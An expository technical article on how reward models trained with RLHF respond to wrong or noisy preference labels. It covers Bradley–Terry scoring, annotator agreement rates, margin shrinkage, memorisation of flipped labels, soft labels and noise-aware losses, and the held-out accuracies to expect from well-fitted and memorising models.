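# Diagnosing whether a reward model has underfit or overfit corrupted preference labels

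## Reward models, preference labels and label errors

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a few seconds of a robot's movement, a single score for how good it is. Developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can choose between two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a second model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

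Some preference labels are wrong because people misread, click the wrong button, or pick an answer that sounds right but isn't. A reward model trained on these labels can fail to learn the real preferences (underfitting) or learn the errors (overfitting). The developer usually doesn't know which labels are wrong, so they have to work out what happened from how often the model's ranking matches the labels, on the pairs it trained on and on pairs it has never seen.

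### From a choice to a score

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave 50 online participants a standard annotation task. One question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". According to response A, Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky, and people may have carried the association over to the Devil. According to response B, Lucifer is a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. One participant picked A. The question, the two responses and that choice make up one preference pair, and the choice is its label.

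A reward model *r* reads the question with each response in turn and returns two scores, r(A) and r(B). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of their matches, connects those scores to the label. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, each item has a hidden strength p > 0, and a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the item's score turns this into

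$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. This let Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shift their model's scores after training so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

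The reward margin is the score of the preferred item minus the score of the other. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log σ(margin), averaged over all pairs. Suppose the model starts out giving both "morning star" responses a score of 0. The margin is 0, the predicted probability of the participant's choice is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise r(A) relative to r(B), which reduces the loss on this pair. At a margin of 2, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the participant had clicked B by accident, the same scores would give a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.13, and training would raise r(B) relative to r(A).

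The formula predicts how often people choose each response, and this prediction can be checked. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, grouped pairs by the gap between the two scores and counted how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the σ curve very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident.

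Reward models and preference labels are not limited to text. RLHF began with Atari games and simulated robots, where a judge compares two short clips of behaviour and the reward model scores each clip by summing the rewards it predicts for the clip's steps. In the 2017 work, a judge could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not be compared, which excluded the pair from the data. An Atari game is a discrete task because the player picks each move from a short list. Generating text is also discrete, since a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a finite vocabulary. Controlling a simulated walking robot is a continuous task because the forces at its joints can take any value in a range. The difference between two clips of such a robot can be arbitrarily small, so there can be many pairs that no judge could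 rank.

### Flips, close calls and systematic errors

If the margin between two responses is 0.8, Bradley–Terry predicts that about 69% of judges will pick the higher-scoring one. The other 31% have not necessarily made a mistake. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that this formula follows exactly if every response has a fixed true utility, every annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the larger total, and the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one). Under these assumptions, each annotator reports their own view faithfully. But the same formula also follows from assuming fixed scores and a random element in the comparison itself, so a developer can't use a good fit to Bradley–Terry to determine whether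 the disagreement came from annotators' personal biases or from randomness in the comparisons.

A random flip is clearly an error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) defines it as swapping the chosen and rejected responses with a fixed probability, whatever the pair contains. An accidental mouse click is close to a random flip. The flip carries no information about the two responses and is just as likely when one is obviously better. The 2017 work on games and robots allowed for such errors by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Half of random answers are correct by chance, so this gives an error rate ε of 5%.

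In a close call, by contrast, two responses are about equally good, or good in different ways, and careful judges split. The split is informative because it means the two scores should be close, so a reward model is right to turn a 55–45 split into a small margin. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same model, to about 80% on the easiest. They also found that labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones but still improved the reward model when kept in the data. Part of the disagreement arises when a single question combines two qualities, because people can agree on each quality and still weigh them differently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on which response was more helpful and 67% on which was safer,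 but only 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

It is hard to say how much of the disagreement is of this respectable sort. Agreement among Stiennon's researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other, which suggests that many splits come from something one person overlooked, or that people give way in conversation. Wu's experiment raises the possibility that some labels don't record a settled preference. On a fifth of the trials, the page that asked participants to justify their choice showed them the response they had rejected as though they had picked it. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. The participant who had chosen the Venus explanation then praised Response B as specific and accurate. Wu acknowledges that some participants may have noticed and kept quiet, so 91% probably overstates the share of swaps they missed.

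A systematic error is a wrong label whose probability depends on what the pair contains or on who is judging. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers still often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. This kind of error recurs in similar pairs, so a reward model can learn it as a rule, and new labels from the same crowdworkers will match that rule.

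You can't tell from a single label which of these produced it. Collecting several labels on the same pair helps somewhat. When Stiennon and colleagues had enough labels to take the majority choice of three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. A majority vote cancels slips that annotators make independently, but not mistakes they share. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair so that they could label more pairs.

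### Accuracy, underfitting and overfitting

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the reward model ranks the two items as the label does. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write it, for a set S of pairs with chosen item y⁺ and rejected item y⁻, as

$$\text{acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{S} \left( \mathbb{1}[r(y^+) > r(y^-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r(y^+) = r(y^-)] \right),$$

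where 𝟙[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Ties count as half, so a model that gives everything the same score gets 50%, as a coin would. The size of the margin plays no part: a correct ranking by 0.01 counts as much as a correct ranking by 5.

Three accuracies come from this one formula, depending on the pairs and labels that go into it.

- Training accuracy uses the pairs that the model trained on and their labels as collected, errors included.
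- Noisy held-out accuracy uses pairs that the model has not seen, with labels that contain errors too.
- Clean held-out accuracy uses unseen pairs and the true preferences.

When a model correctly ranks a held-out pair whose label is wrong, its noisy held-out accuracy goes down and its clean held-out accuracy goes up. Developers want to know the clean accuracy, but they can measure it only where the correct labels are known, such as in a game with a built-in score or an experiment where researchers deliberately flipped trusted labels.

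A reward model underfits when it fails to learn real preferences that the labels reflect. It overfits to label errors when it learns the mistakes in particular training labels, which makes it less accurate on unseen pairs. This is narrower than overfitting in general, which can happen even with perfect labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of general overfitting. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs in which every response appears eight times. When the researchers shuffled these pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step stopped the overfitting and gave much better validation accuracy. This change addressed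 the repetition of responses, so the result doesn't show how far the model had been learning wrong labels.

A reward model can underfit and overfit at once. It might memorise a few wrong labels on pairs that contain a distinctive phrase and miss a preference for factual accuracy that is hard to detect but runs through the whole dataset. An average can easily hide this. Stiennon and colleagues tested a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on summaries that people had edited to improve them. The model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which human evaluators chose it. When the edits made the summary shorter, though, the figures were 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. That looks like underfitting on those edits, unless the training labels favoured longer summaries, in which case the model had learned that bias from them.

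### How often people agree

Papers on label noise tend to quote the same few agreement rates to show how common it is. Shen and colleagues give 76% for summarisation and 73% for following instructions, and 63% is often quoted for HH-RLHF, the dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic collected for the work by Bai and colleagues. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The papers that first reported these rates compare quite different groups of people. Newer measurements fall in much the same range. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, four annotators judged every pair and agreed only 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the kind of task. The annotators had all passed a screening test on pairs with an easy answer.

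| Source | Who against whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators against researchers, one subset | 77% ± 2% |
| | Researchers against each other, same subset | 73% ± 4% |
| | Annotators against each other, training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who labelled the training data, against each other | 72.6% ± 1.5% |
| | Annotators who did not, against each other | 77.3% ± 1.3% |
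| Bai and colleagues | Researchers against crowdworkers, about 320 pairs | about 63% |
| Wu | New participants against existing HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% |

Shen and colleagues attribute the 76% figure to Stiennon and colleagues, whose own headline figure for agreement between annotators and researchers is 77%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports the 77% correctly. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead presents 76% as the rate at which OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other, and 63% as the rate among Anthropic's annotators. The one-point discrepancy hardly matters, but the change in who is being compared does, because the same percentage then implies a different error rate. Agreement between two annotators reflects the errors of both, while agreement with a trusted judge reflects only the annotator's.

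Even the 77% applies only to a subset with summaries from a single model, excluding every case where either side was indifferent. Across all the training data, the estimated agreement between annotators and researchers is 73%. The 73% for instruction following does measure agreement among annotators. Oddly, the annotators who had not gone through the screening test agreed with each other more often, at 77.3%.

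The 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers needs the most cautious reading. Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample of about 320 pairs was a poor one, because their reward models also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Sampling error alone is nearly three points. But the dataset already excluded pairs on which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement. The largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Training may have averaged out some individual mistakes, but 320 pairs are too few to establish this.

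A reward model's accuracy can look mediocre and still be close to the rate at which annotators agree with each other. The annotators whose labels trained the reward models of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The models predicted those annotators' choices 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other annotators 69.6% of the time.

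## How cross-entropy training responds to wrong labels

### With unlimited data, flips shrink the margins

Suppose a developer could collect any number of labels on the same two responses, A and B, and that an accurate label would favour A with probability p. Now let each label flip with probability ε. A collected label favours A if the accurate label favoured A and didn't flip, or if it favoured B and did. The share of collected labels that favour A is therefore

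$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

If m is the score of A minus the score of B, the average cross-entropy loss on these labels is −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m). Its slope is σ(m) − q, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals q, which happens at

$$m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, along with its inverse, which recovers the undistorted margin from the distorted one when ε is known.

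Rearranging the first formula gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). If ε is below one half, q is above one half exactly when p is, so random flips don't change which response should score higher, but they do shrink the margin between the two scores. Even if every accurate label favours A, q cannot exceed 1 − ε, and the margin cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε).

| True margin | Best margin at ε = 0.1 | Best margin at ε = 0.3 |
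|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 0.85 |

Small margins are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, while large ones are capped. At ε = 0.3, the model can barely distinguish a strong preference from a unanimous one. Wu measured this kind of shrinkage in language reward models. It doesn't show up in accuracy, but it weakens the training signal for the RLHF policy, which trains on the scores themselves.

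### One score per item cannot fit flipped labels

A reward model gives each item one score, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. The calculation so far ignores this constraint and treats each pair separately.

Take three answers to one question, with A far better than B and B far better than C, so that accurate labels always favour the better answer. Let ε be 0.1, with equal numbers of each comparison. For each pair on its own, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20. But the A–C margin is the sum of the other two, and two steps of 2.20 would make it 4.39. The best compromise has two equal steps of size s. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

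$$\sigma(s) + \sigma(2s) = 2(1-\varepsilon) = 1.8,$$

which holds at s ≈ 1.63, with an A–C margin of 3.27. The fitted model predicts that 16% of labels will favour B over A and just under 4% will favour C over A. The actual figure is 10% for both. More data won't remove this misfit, because the flipped labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry formula for any set of scores.

The ranking is still correct in this example, but it may not be when the comparisons are unevenly spread. Suppose four answers, A to D, have true scores of 12, 8, 4 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. Unlimited clean labels would recover all four scores. With 10% flips, the learned margin is 2.20 for A–D and 2.05 for each of the other two pairs. This puts B 4.09 above D and A only 2.20 above D, so the model ranks B above A, although A's true score is 4 higher. This arrangement is extreme,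 and a language model can also use the text of A and B to score them, but the example shows that flips can be relied on to preserve the order only for pairs like those that annotators compared.

### Shared patterns first, individual errors later

Real datasets are finite and often have a single label per pair. Many of those labels favour the lower-scoring item even when nobody makes a mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them disagreed with the noiseless ranking. The scaling trend persisted, though the authors suspect that more samples are needed before the noise averages out. This sampling noise leaves the margin that minimises expected loss at its true value, whereas flipped labels shrink it, but the two can't be told apart from a single label.

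How strongly a label changes the model's parameters during training depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the margin. This slope has size 1 − σ(margin), which is the probability the model gives to the rejected response. All margins start at 0, so the slope initially has size 0.5 for every label. Correct and wrong labels push the parameters in opposite directions on any feature that the better responses share, such as factual accuracy. If 10% of labels are wrong, the correct ones outweigh them nine to one, and the model learns the feature.

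Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong and the reward model has learned to give the better response in each pair a margin of 2. Each correct label then pushes the margin up with a gradient of magnitude 0.12, and each wrong label pushes it down with one of 0.88. Averaged over the dataset, the correct labels contribute 0.107 and the wrong ones 0.088. At a margin of 2.20 the two contributions are equal, so the wrong labels supply half of the total gradient magnitude. Relying more on the feature shared across pairs would now raise the loss. The model can only lower the loss further by fitting labels individually, using details specific to each pair, such as an odd phrase.

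In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved that a linear classifier can first learn from the correct labels and later memorise the wrong ones. Their data form two clusters, each much wider than the distance between their centres, in a space with somewhat fewer dimensions than there are data points. Gradient descent first moves the classifier towards the correct boundary, so it predicts the true labels of more of the mislabelled points. Meanwhile, the correctly labelled points contribute less to the gradient and the mislabelled points contribute more, until the classifier memorises every wrong label. The proof needs the high dimension because it provides enough directions unrelated to the true boundary to fit each error separately. They also trained an image-recognition network on a standard set of photographs with 40%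 of the labels flipped at random. The network at first predicted the true labels of many mislabelled images, then later switched to the wrong ones.

A network can train for many epochs (full passes through the data) before it starts to memorise wrong labels. In *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021), a network learned mostly useful patterns for its first 20 epochs, began to memorise wrong labels between epochs 20 and 40, and then lost test accuracy as memorisation dominated. A scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 75, which normally helps a network converge, let it memorise many more wrong labels.

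A model can memorise wrong labels without overfitting. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on arithmetic-style problems with some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Up to step 5,000, the models tended to give the correct answer even to problems whose training answer was wrong. After that, they began to reproduce the wrong answers. By the end, they had near-perfect accuracy both at reproducing the training answers, right and wrong, and at solving unseen problems. Addition has an exact rule that gives the answer to every other problem, but human preferences don't, so a reward model seems more likely to overfit when it memorises wrong labels.

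Reward models can memorise correct labels as well as wrong ones. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two preference datasets. For every pair, they compared the probability that the model gave to the human's choice when the pair was in the training data and when it was not. The gap was largest where people had expressed a strong preference. These labels are presumably among the most reliable, and the models could lower their loss on them by widening the margin between the two responses' scores. In one dataset the training objective used the strength of preference directly, which may explain part of this, but strength also predicted memorisation in the other dataset, where the objective didn't use it. The models also memorised pairs in which a response from a generally less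 popular chatbot had won. Those labels may be a mix of right and wrong ones. A gap between training and held-out accuracy is therefore evidence of memorisation, but it doesn't measure how many wrong labels the model has memorised.

### Why loss can worsen while accuracy holds

Suppose a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs as their labels do, with a margin of 1 on every pair. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training increases every margin to 4 without changing any rankings, accuracy stays at 70% but the loss rises to 1.22, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that scores every response 0. The average rises because the loss on incorrectly ranked pairs keeps growing with the margin, while the loss on correctly ranked pairs soon levels off near zero.

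*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an extreme example using a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which each option ("arm") has a hidden value. The three arms have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times, but arm 1 with arm 3 only once. Arm 1 beats arm 3 with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73 under the Bradley–Terry formula, so arm 3 has a 0.27 chance of winning their only comparison. This chance reflects ordinary variation between two items whose scores differ by 1, without any flipped labels. Flips at a rate of 10% would raise it to 0.32.

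If arm 3 does win, the only term in the loss that involves it is

$$-\log \sigma(r_3 - r_1) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_3 - r_1)}\right).$$

This term falls as r₃ rises, however high r₃ already is, so no finite score minimises the loss. When fully trained, the reward model scores arm 3 infinitely higher than arm 1, and a second model that maximises this reward picks arm 3, which is worth nothing. The thousand comparisons between arms 1 and 2 can't correct this, because they contain no information about arm 3. If arm 1 wins the single comparison instead, r₃ falls without limit. The order is then correct, but a single label doesn't justify infinite confidence in it.

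In a held-out set with the same mix of comparisons, about one pair in a thousand involves arm 3. Ranking arm 3 wrongly lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the held-out loss grows without bound. Zhu and colleagues proved that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons there is a three-armed problem in which this happens with probability at least 0.09. The 0.09 comes from multiplying the 0.36 chance that arm 3 appears exactly once by the chance, just over 0.26, that it wins that comparison.

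Scores take time to diverge to infinity, which helps to explain why developers often stop after one epoch. The same paper analyses a single gradient step from equal scores, in which each arm's score moves in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example, arm 1 would typically have about 730 wins and 270 losses, so its score moves by about +460 units and arm 3's by +1. Arm 1 still ranks first, but arm 2 moves by about −460 and ends far below arm 3, although the two are equally good. Stopping early keeps rare comparisons from dominating, but the scores then partly reflect how often each item appeared.

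In a dataset with one label per pair, almost every response is like the bandit's third arm. A neural network can still learn from such data because its scores share parameters, so a label on one response also affects the scores of similar ones. The more capacity a network has to treat each response as a separate case, the more closely its behavior matches the bandit's.

### Replacing certain labels with probabilities

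Training pushes the margin m, A's score minus B's, to grow without limit only when the label is treated as certain. A soft label replaces "A won" with a probability y that A is better. The loss on that pair is then −y log σ(m) − (1 − y) log σ(−m), which is smallest at the finite margin m = log(y/(1 − y)).

Iterative Data Smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues proposed, obtains y from the reward model as it trains. After each epoch it moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

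$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,y_{\text{old}} + \beta\,\sigma(m).$$

The language experiments used β = 0.7. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability of only 0.3 after the first epoch, the label drops from 1 to 0.51, and the size of the pair's gradient with respect to the score difference falls from 0.70 to 0.21. When two arms are compared many times, their scores change faster than the labels, so the predicted win probability approaches the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. When two arms are rarely compared, the labels reach one half first, and the two scores stay close together.

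The method must be stopped before it converges. With unlimited data, scores and labels both stop changing only when every item has the same score, which would erase the preferences. A variant with a better theoretical end point did worse in preliminary experiments. Zhu and colleagues tested the original version on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, using reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters and labels drawn from a larger reward model treated as the truth. Ordinary training began to overfit after one to two epochs, while the loss under smoothing kept falling. On summarisation data, ordinary training lost little held-out accuracy and the two methods differed only slightly in loss, but the language models trained against the resulting reward models still differed significantly in true reward.

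Cohere has since used soft labels in production. According to *Command A* (2025), its report on the language model of that name, a second epoch on the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance", which the company attributes to memorisation. Cohere instead trains its reward model in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples relabelled by an ensemble of reward models, then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. The most trusted labels have a value of 0.999, which sets a target margin of 6.9, and trusted ties have a value of 0.5, which sets a target margin of 0.

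Label smoothing is the simplest version of the idea. It gives every label the same probability 1 − α of being right:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\log\sigma(-m).$$

With label smoothing, a single comparison can push the margin no further than log((1 − α)/α), which is 2.94 at α = 0.05. This fixes the problem in the bandit example. But the smoothed loss equals the average loss from flipping each label with probability α, so smoothing compresses margins just as flips do. If 10% of labels are already wrong, smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers the margin's ceiling from 2.20 to 1.52. Smoothing therefore limits overconfidence but does not correct for the wrong labels. Results vary in practice. *GRAM* (2025), which trains a reward model to state its preference as text, calls label smoothing critical for that purpose but notes that it has not been very helpful for language models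 in general.

### Building the error rate into the loss

Another option is to keep the labels as they are and change what the model predicts. If a fraction ε of labels flip, the probability of seeing a label that favours A is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). Training on the negative logarithm of this probability leaves the model free to be certain that A is better while still expecting some labels to say otherwise. The 2017 work on games and robots did this with its allowance for randomly answering judges. The loss that Wang, Liu and colleagues propose is the same up to a constant:

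$$L = -\log\frac{e^{m} + a}{e^{m} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

In the three-answer example, the conflict disappears. The steps can grow as large as the true preferences warrant, and the predicted share of labels favouring the better answer approaches 90% for all three pairs.

The error-aware loss also has a smaller gradient on labels that look wrong. At a margin of −4 and with ε = 0.1, its gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.12, compared with 0.98 for ordinary cross-entropy. This protects the model from memorising flipped labels that contradict a pattern it has learned. But the gradient is just as small for a correct label that the model scores as unlikely, so a model could learn a crude rule early, such as scoring longer answers higher, and then learn little from the labels that contradict it. The error-aware loss also doesn't stop the score from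 growing to infinity in the bandit, because the loss on a single comparison still falls as the margin grows.

Wang, Liu and colleagues treat the assumed error rate as a setting to tune, and prove that the best solution is still unbiased if this rate is higher than the true one. But their analysis assumes that one response in each pair is certainly better, which isn't true of close calls. If 70% of careful judges prefer A, no labels are flipped and the developer assumes an error rate of ε = 0.2, the best margin is 1.61 instead of 0.85, so the model ranks the responses correctly but is overconfident.

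*CleanRM* (2026) corrects the loss itself, so that its average over the possible flips equals the loss on clean labels. When labels flip at random with probability ε, the conditions it sets out give

$$\tilde{L}(m) = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The correction is unbiased if the noise rates, which the method estimates separately for each pair, are correct. However, it is unbiased only on average, and the corrected loss on a single label tends to minus infinity as m grows. Memorising labels can therefore lower a flexible model's loss even further than under ordinary cross-entropy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) adds that estimating noise rates can be brittle in reward modelling because the data are high-dimensional.

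*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to identify wrong labels in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method flags labels that conflict with the model's own margins. In an experiment with known flips, it flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the correct ones, and at most half of the flagged labels were wrong. It therefore gives flagged labels less weight instead of reversing them.

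### When training loss fell to zero

A pair's margin is a better guide to whether its label is correct when the margin is very high or very low. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models, on average, disagreed with labels they had trained on. The researchers then had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest.

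Next, the researchers divided the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. On the tenth with the highest margins, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose. Memorised errors are an unlikely cause, because these labels were the least likely to be wrong. In one such pair, the preferred response refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied it. The researchers think the model had learned surface patterns that were enough to separate such easy pairs. With soft labels, the training loss could no longer reach zero, and performance on the validation set improved considerably. A training loss of zero can therefore occur either because the model has memorised errors or because the labels are too easy.

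A model trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing the labels in those tenths fixed this. The researchers had selected these pairs because their labels contradicted what ten models had learned from the full dataset. A model trained on random flips selected in this way would also learn the opposite of the majority pattern, so the result does not show that the errors in HH-RLHF follow a consistent pattern.

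With the whole dataset, training and validation accuracy rose almost together during the first epoch. After that, training accuracy kept rising, while validation accuracy stalled and then slipped. The group's peer-reviewed follow-up, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), measured this decline on three versions of the validation set: the original labels, GPT-4's labels, and only the pairs on which the two agreed. Under ordinary training, accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps on all three and then fell. Reversing the labels of the lowest tenth, or smoothing them, kept accuracy stable. These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4's labels used as a proxy for the correct ones. The paper acknowledges that its evaluation may not be stringent, because no clean set of human preferences exists.

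Ordinary cross-entropy training reached a higher peak validation accuracy than the error-correcting methods when measured against the original labels, but not when measured against GPT-4's labels. The paper attributes the higher peak to fitting noise, but purely random flips can't produce it, because a flip in the training data carries no information about which held-out labels have flipped. If GPT-4's labels are a fair guide, some of the same errors must occur in both the training and validation sets, and the model gained part of its validation accuracy by learning them.

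## The accuracies expected of well-fitted, underfitted and overfitted models

When labels are flipped purely at random, simple arithmetic on the error rate ε predicts the accuracies of a model that learned the preferences, one that missed some of them, and one that memorised its training labels.

### Converting clean accuracy into noisy accuracy

Suppose every held-out pair has a definite true preference, and its label flips with probability ε whatever the pair contains. Let c be the model's clean accuracy. The model matches the label if both are right, which has probability c(1 − ε), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − c)ε. A pair has only two possible orders, so a wrong ranking always matches a wrong label. Adding the two gives

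$$\text{noisy accuracy} = c(1-\varepsilon) + (1-c)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,c.$$

At ε = 0.2, a model with 90% clean accuracy scores 74% on noisy labels, and a perfect model scores 80%. A model that guesses scores 50% at any error rate. The gap between a guessing model and a perfect one is therefore 50 points on clean labels, 30 at ε = 0.2 and 10 at ε = 0.4. The models stay in the same order, apart from sampling error, because noisy accuracy rises with clean accuracy when ε is below one half. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) makes the equivalent point that, when flips are symmetric, correcting validation scores for noise can't change which model scores best.

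The formula assumes that the model is no more likely to misrank a pair whose label is wrong than one whose label is right. This assumption fails when errors cluster on difficult pairs. Suppose half the pairs are obvious and have no wrong labels, while the other half are subtle and have 40% wrong labels, so ε is 0.2. A model that ranks every obvious pair and 60% of the subtle pairs correctly has a clean accuracy of 80%. The formula predicts a noisy accuracy of 68%, but the model scores 76%.

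### A perfect model and a full memoriser

A perfect model disagrees with every flipped label and agrees with all the others. Its training accuracy and noisy held-out accuracy are both 1 − ε, and its clean accuracy is 100%.

A full memoriser reproduces every training label, so its training accuracy is 100%. That alone doesn't determine how it ranks new pairs. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, fill this gap with an assumption they call generalisation in distribution. They split a noisy dataset randomly in half, train a network on one half and test it on the other. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the network has enough capacity, they claim, its predictions on new items contain the same errors at the same rates as the training labels. In their notation,

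$$P(\text{prediction} = j \mid \text{true class} = i) = T_{ij},$$

where T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an item of class i carries the label j. If 20% of the cats in the training data have the label "dog", the network will call 20% of new cats dogs.

The theorem that follows concerns accuracy on noisy test labels. If the errors in the predictions and in the test labels are independent, both equal j with probability T<sub>ij</sub>², so accuracy on class i is the sum of T<sub>ij</sub>² over all j. For preference pairs this gives

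$$\text{noisy held-out accuracy} = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2,$$

with a clean accuracy of 1 − ε. Putting c = 1 − ε into the conversion formula gives the same result.

| ε | Perfect model: training | Noisy held-out | Clean held-out | Full memoriser: training | Noisy held-out | Clean held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 80% |
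| 0.3 | 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 52% | 60% |

On noisy held-out labels, the perfect model's accuracy exceeds the memoriser's by ε(1 − 2ε), which is at most 12.5 percentage points. On clean labels, the difference is ε. At ε = 0.4, label noise therefore reduces the difference from 40 points to 8.

### Do trained networks behave like the memoriser?

The theorem depends on the assumption about new items, which Chen and colleagues support with experiments but don't prove. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, conjecture a broader version of the assumption and prove it for one simple method, the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier gives each new item the label of the most similar training item. If that label is wrong with probability ε, so is the prediction. An error that a neural network has memorised may affect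 its predictions for similar items in much the same way, although the network doesn't look up neighbours.

Chen and colleagues tested their formulas on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using a 110-layer network. In one version, wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine classes. In the other, every mislabeled image from a given class got the same wrong label, which gives (1 − ε)² + ε², the same formula as for preference pairs. Test accuracy followed the predicted curve in both versions, though it sometimes fell slightly below. They attributed part of the shortfall to mistakes the network would make even with clean labels.

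The network's accuracy on its training labels was only 58% when 70% of them were wrong, and 40% when 80% were wrong. The researchers had randomly cropped and mirrored the images during training, which makes individual labels harder to memorise. Both accuracies are still well above 1 − ε, which is 30% and 20% respectively. A network can therefore make the memoriser's errors on new data without scoring 100% in training.

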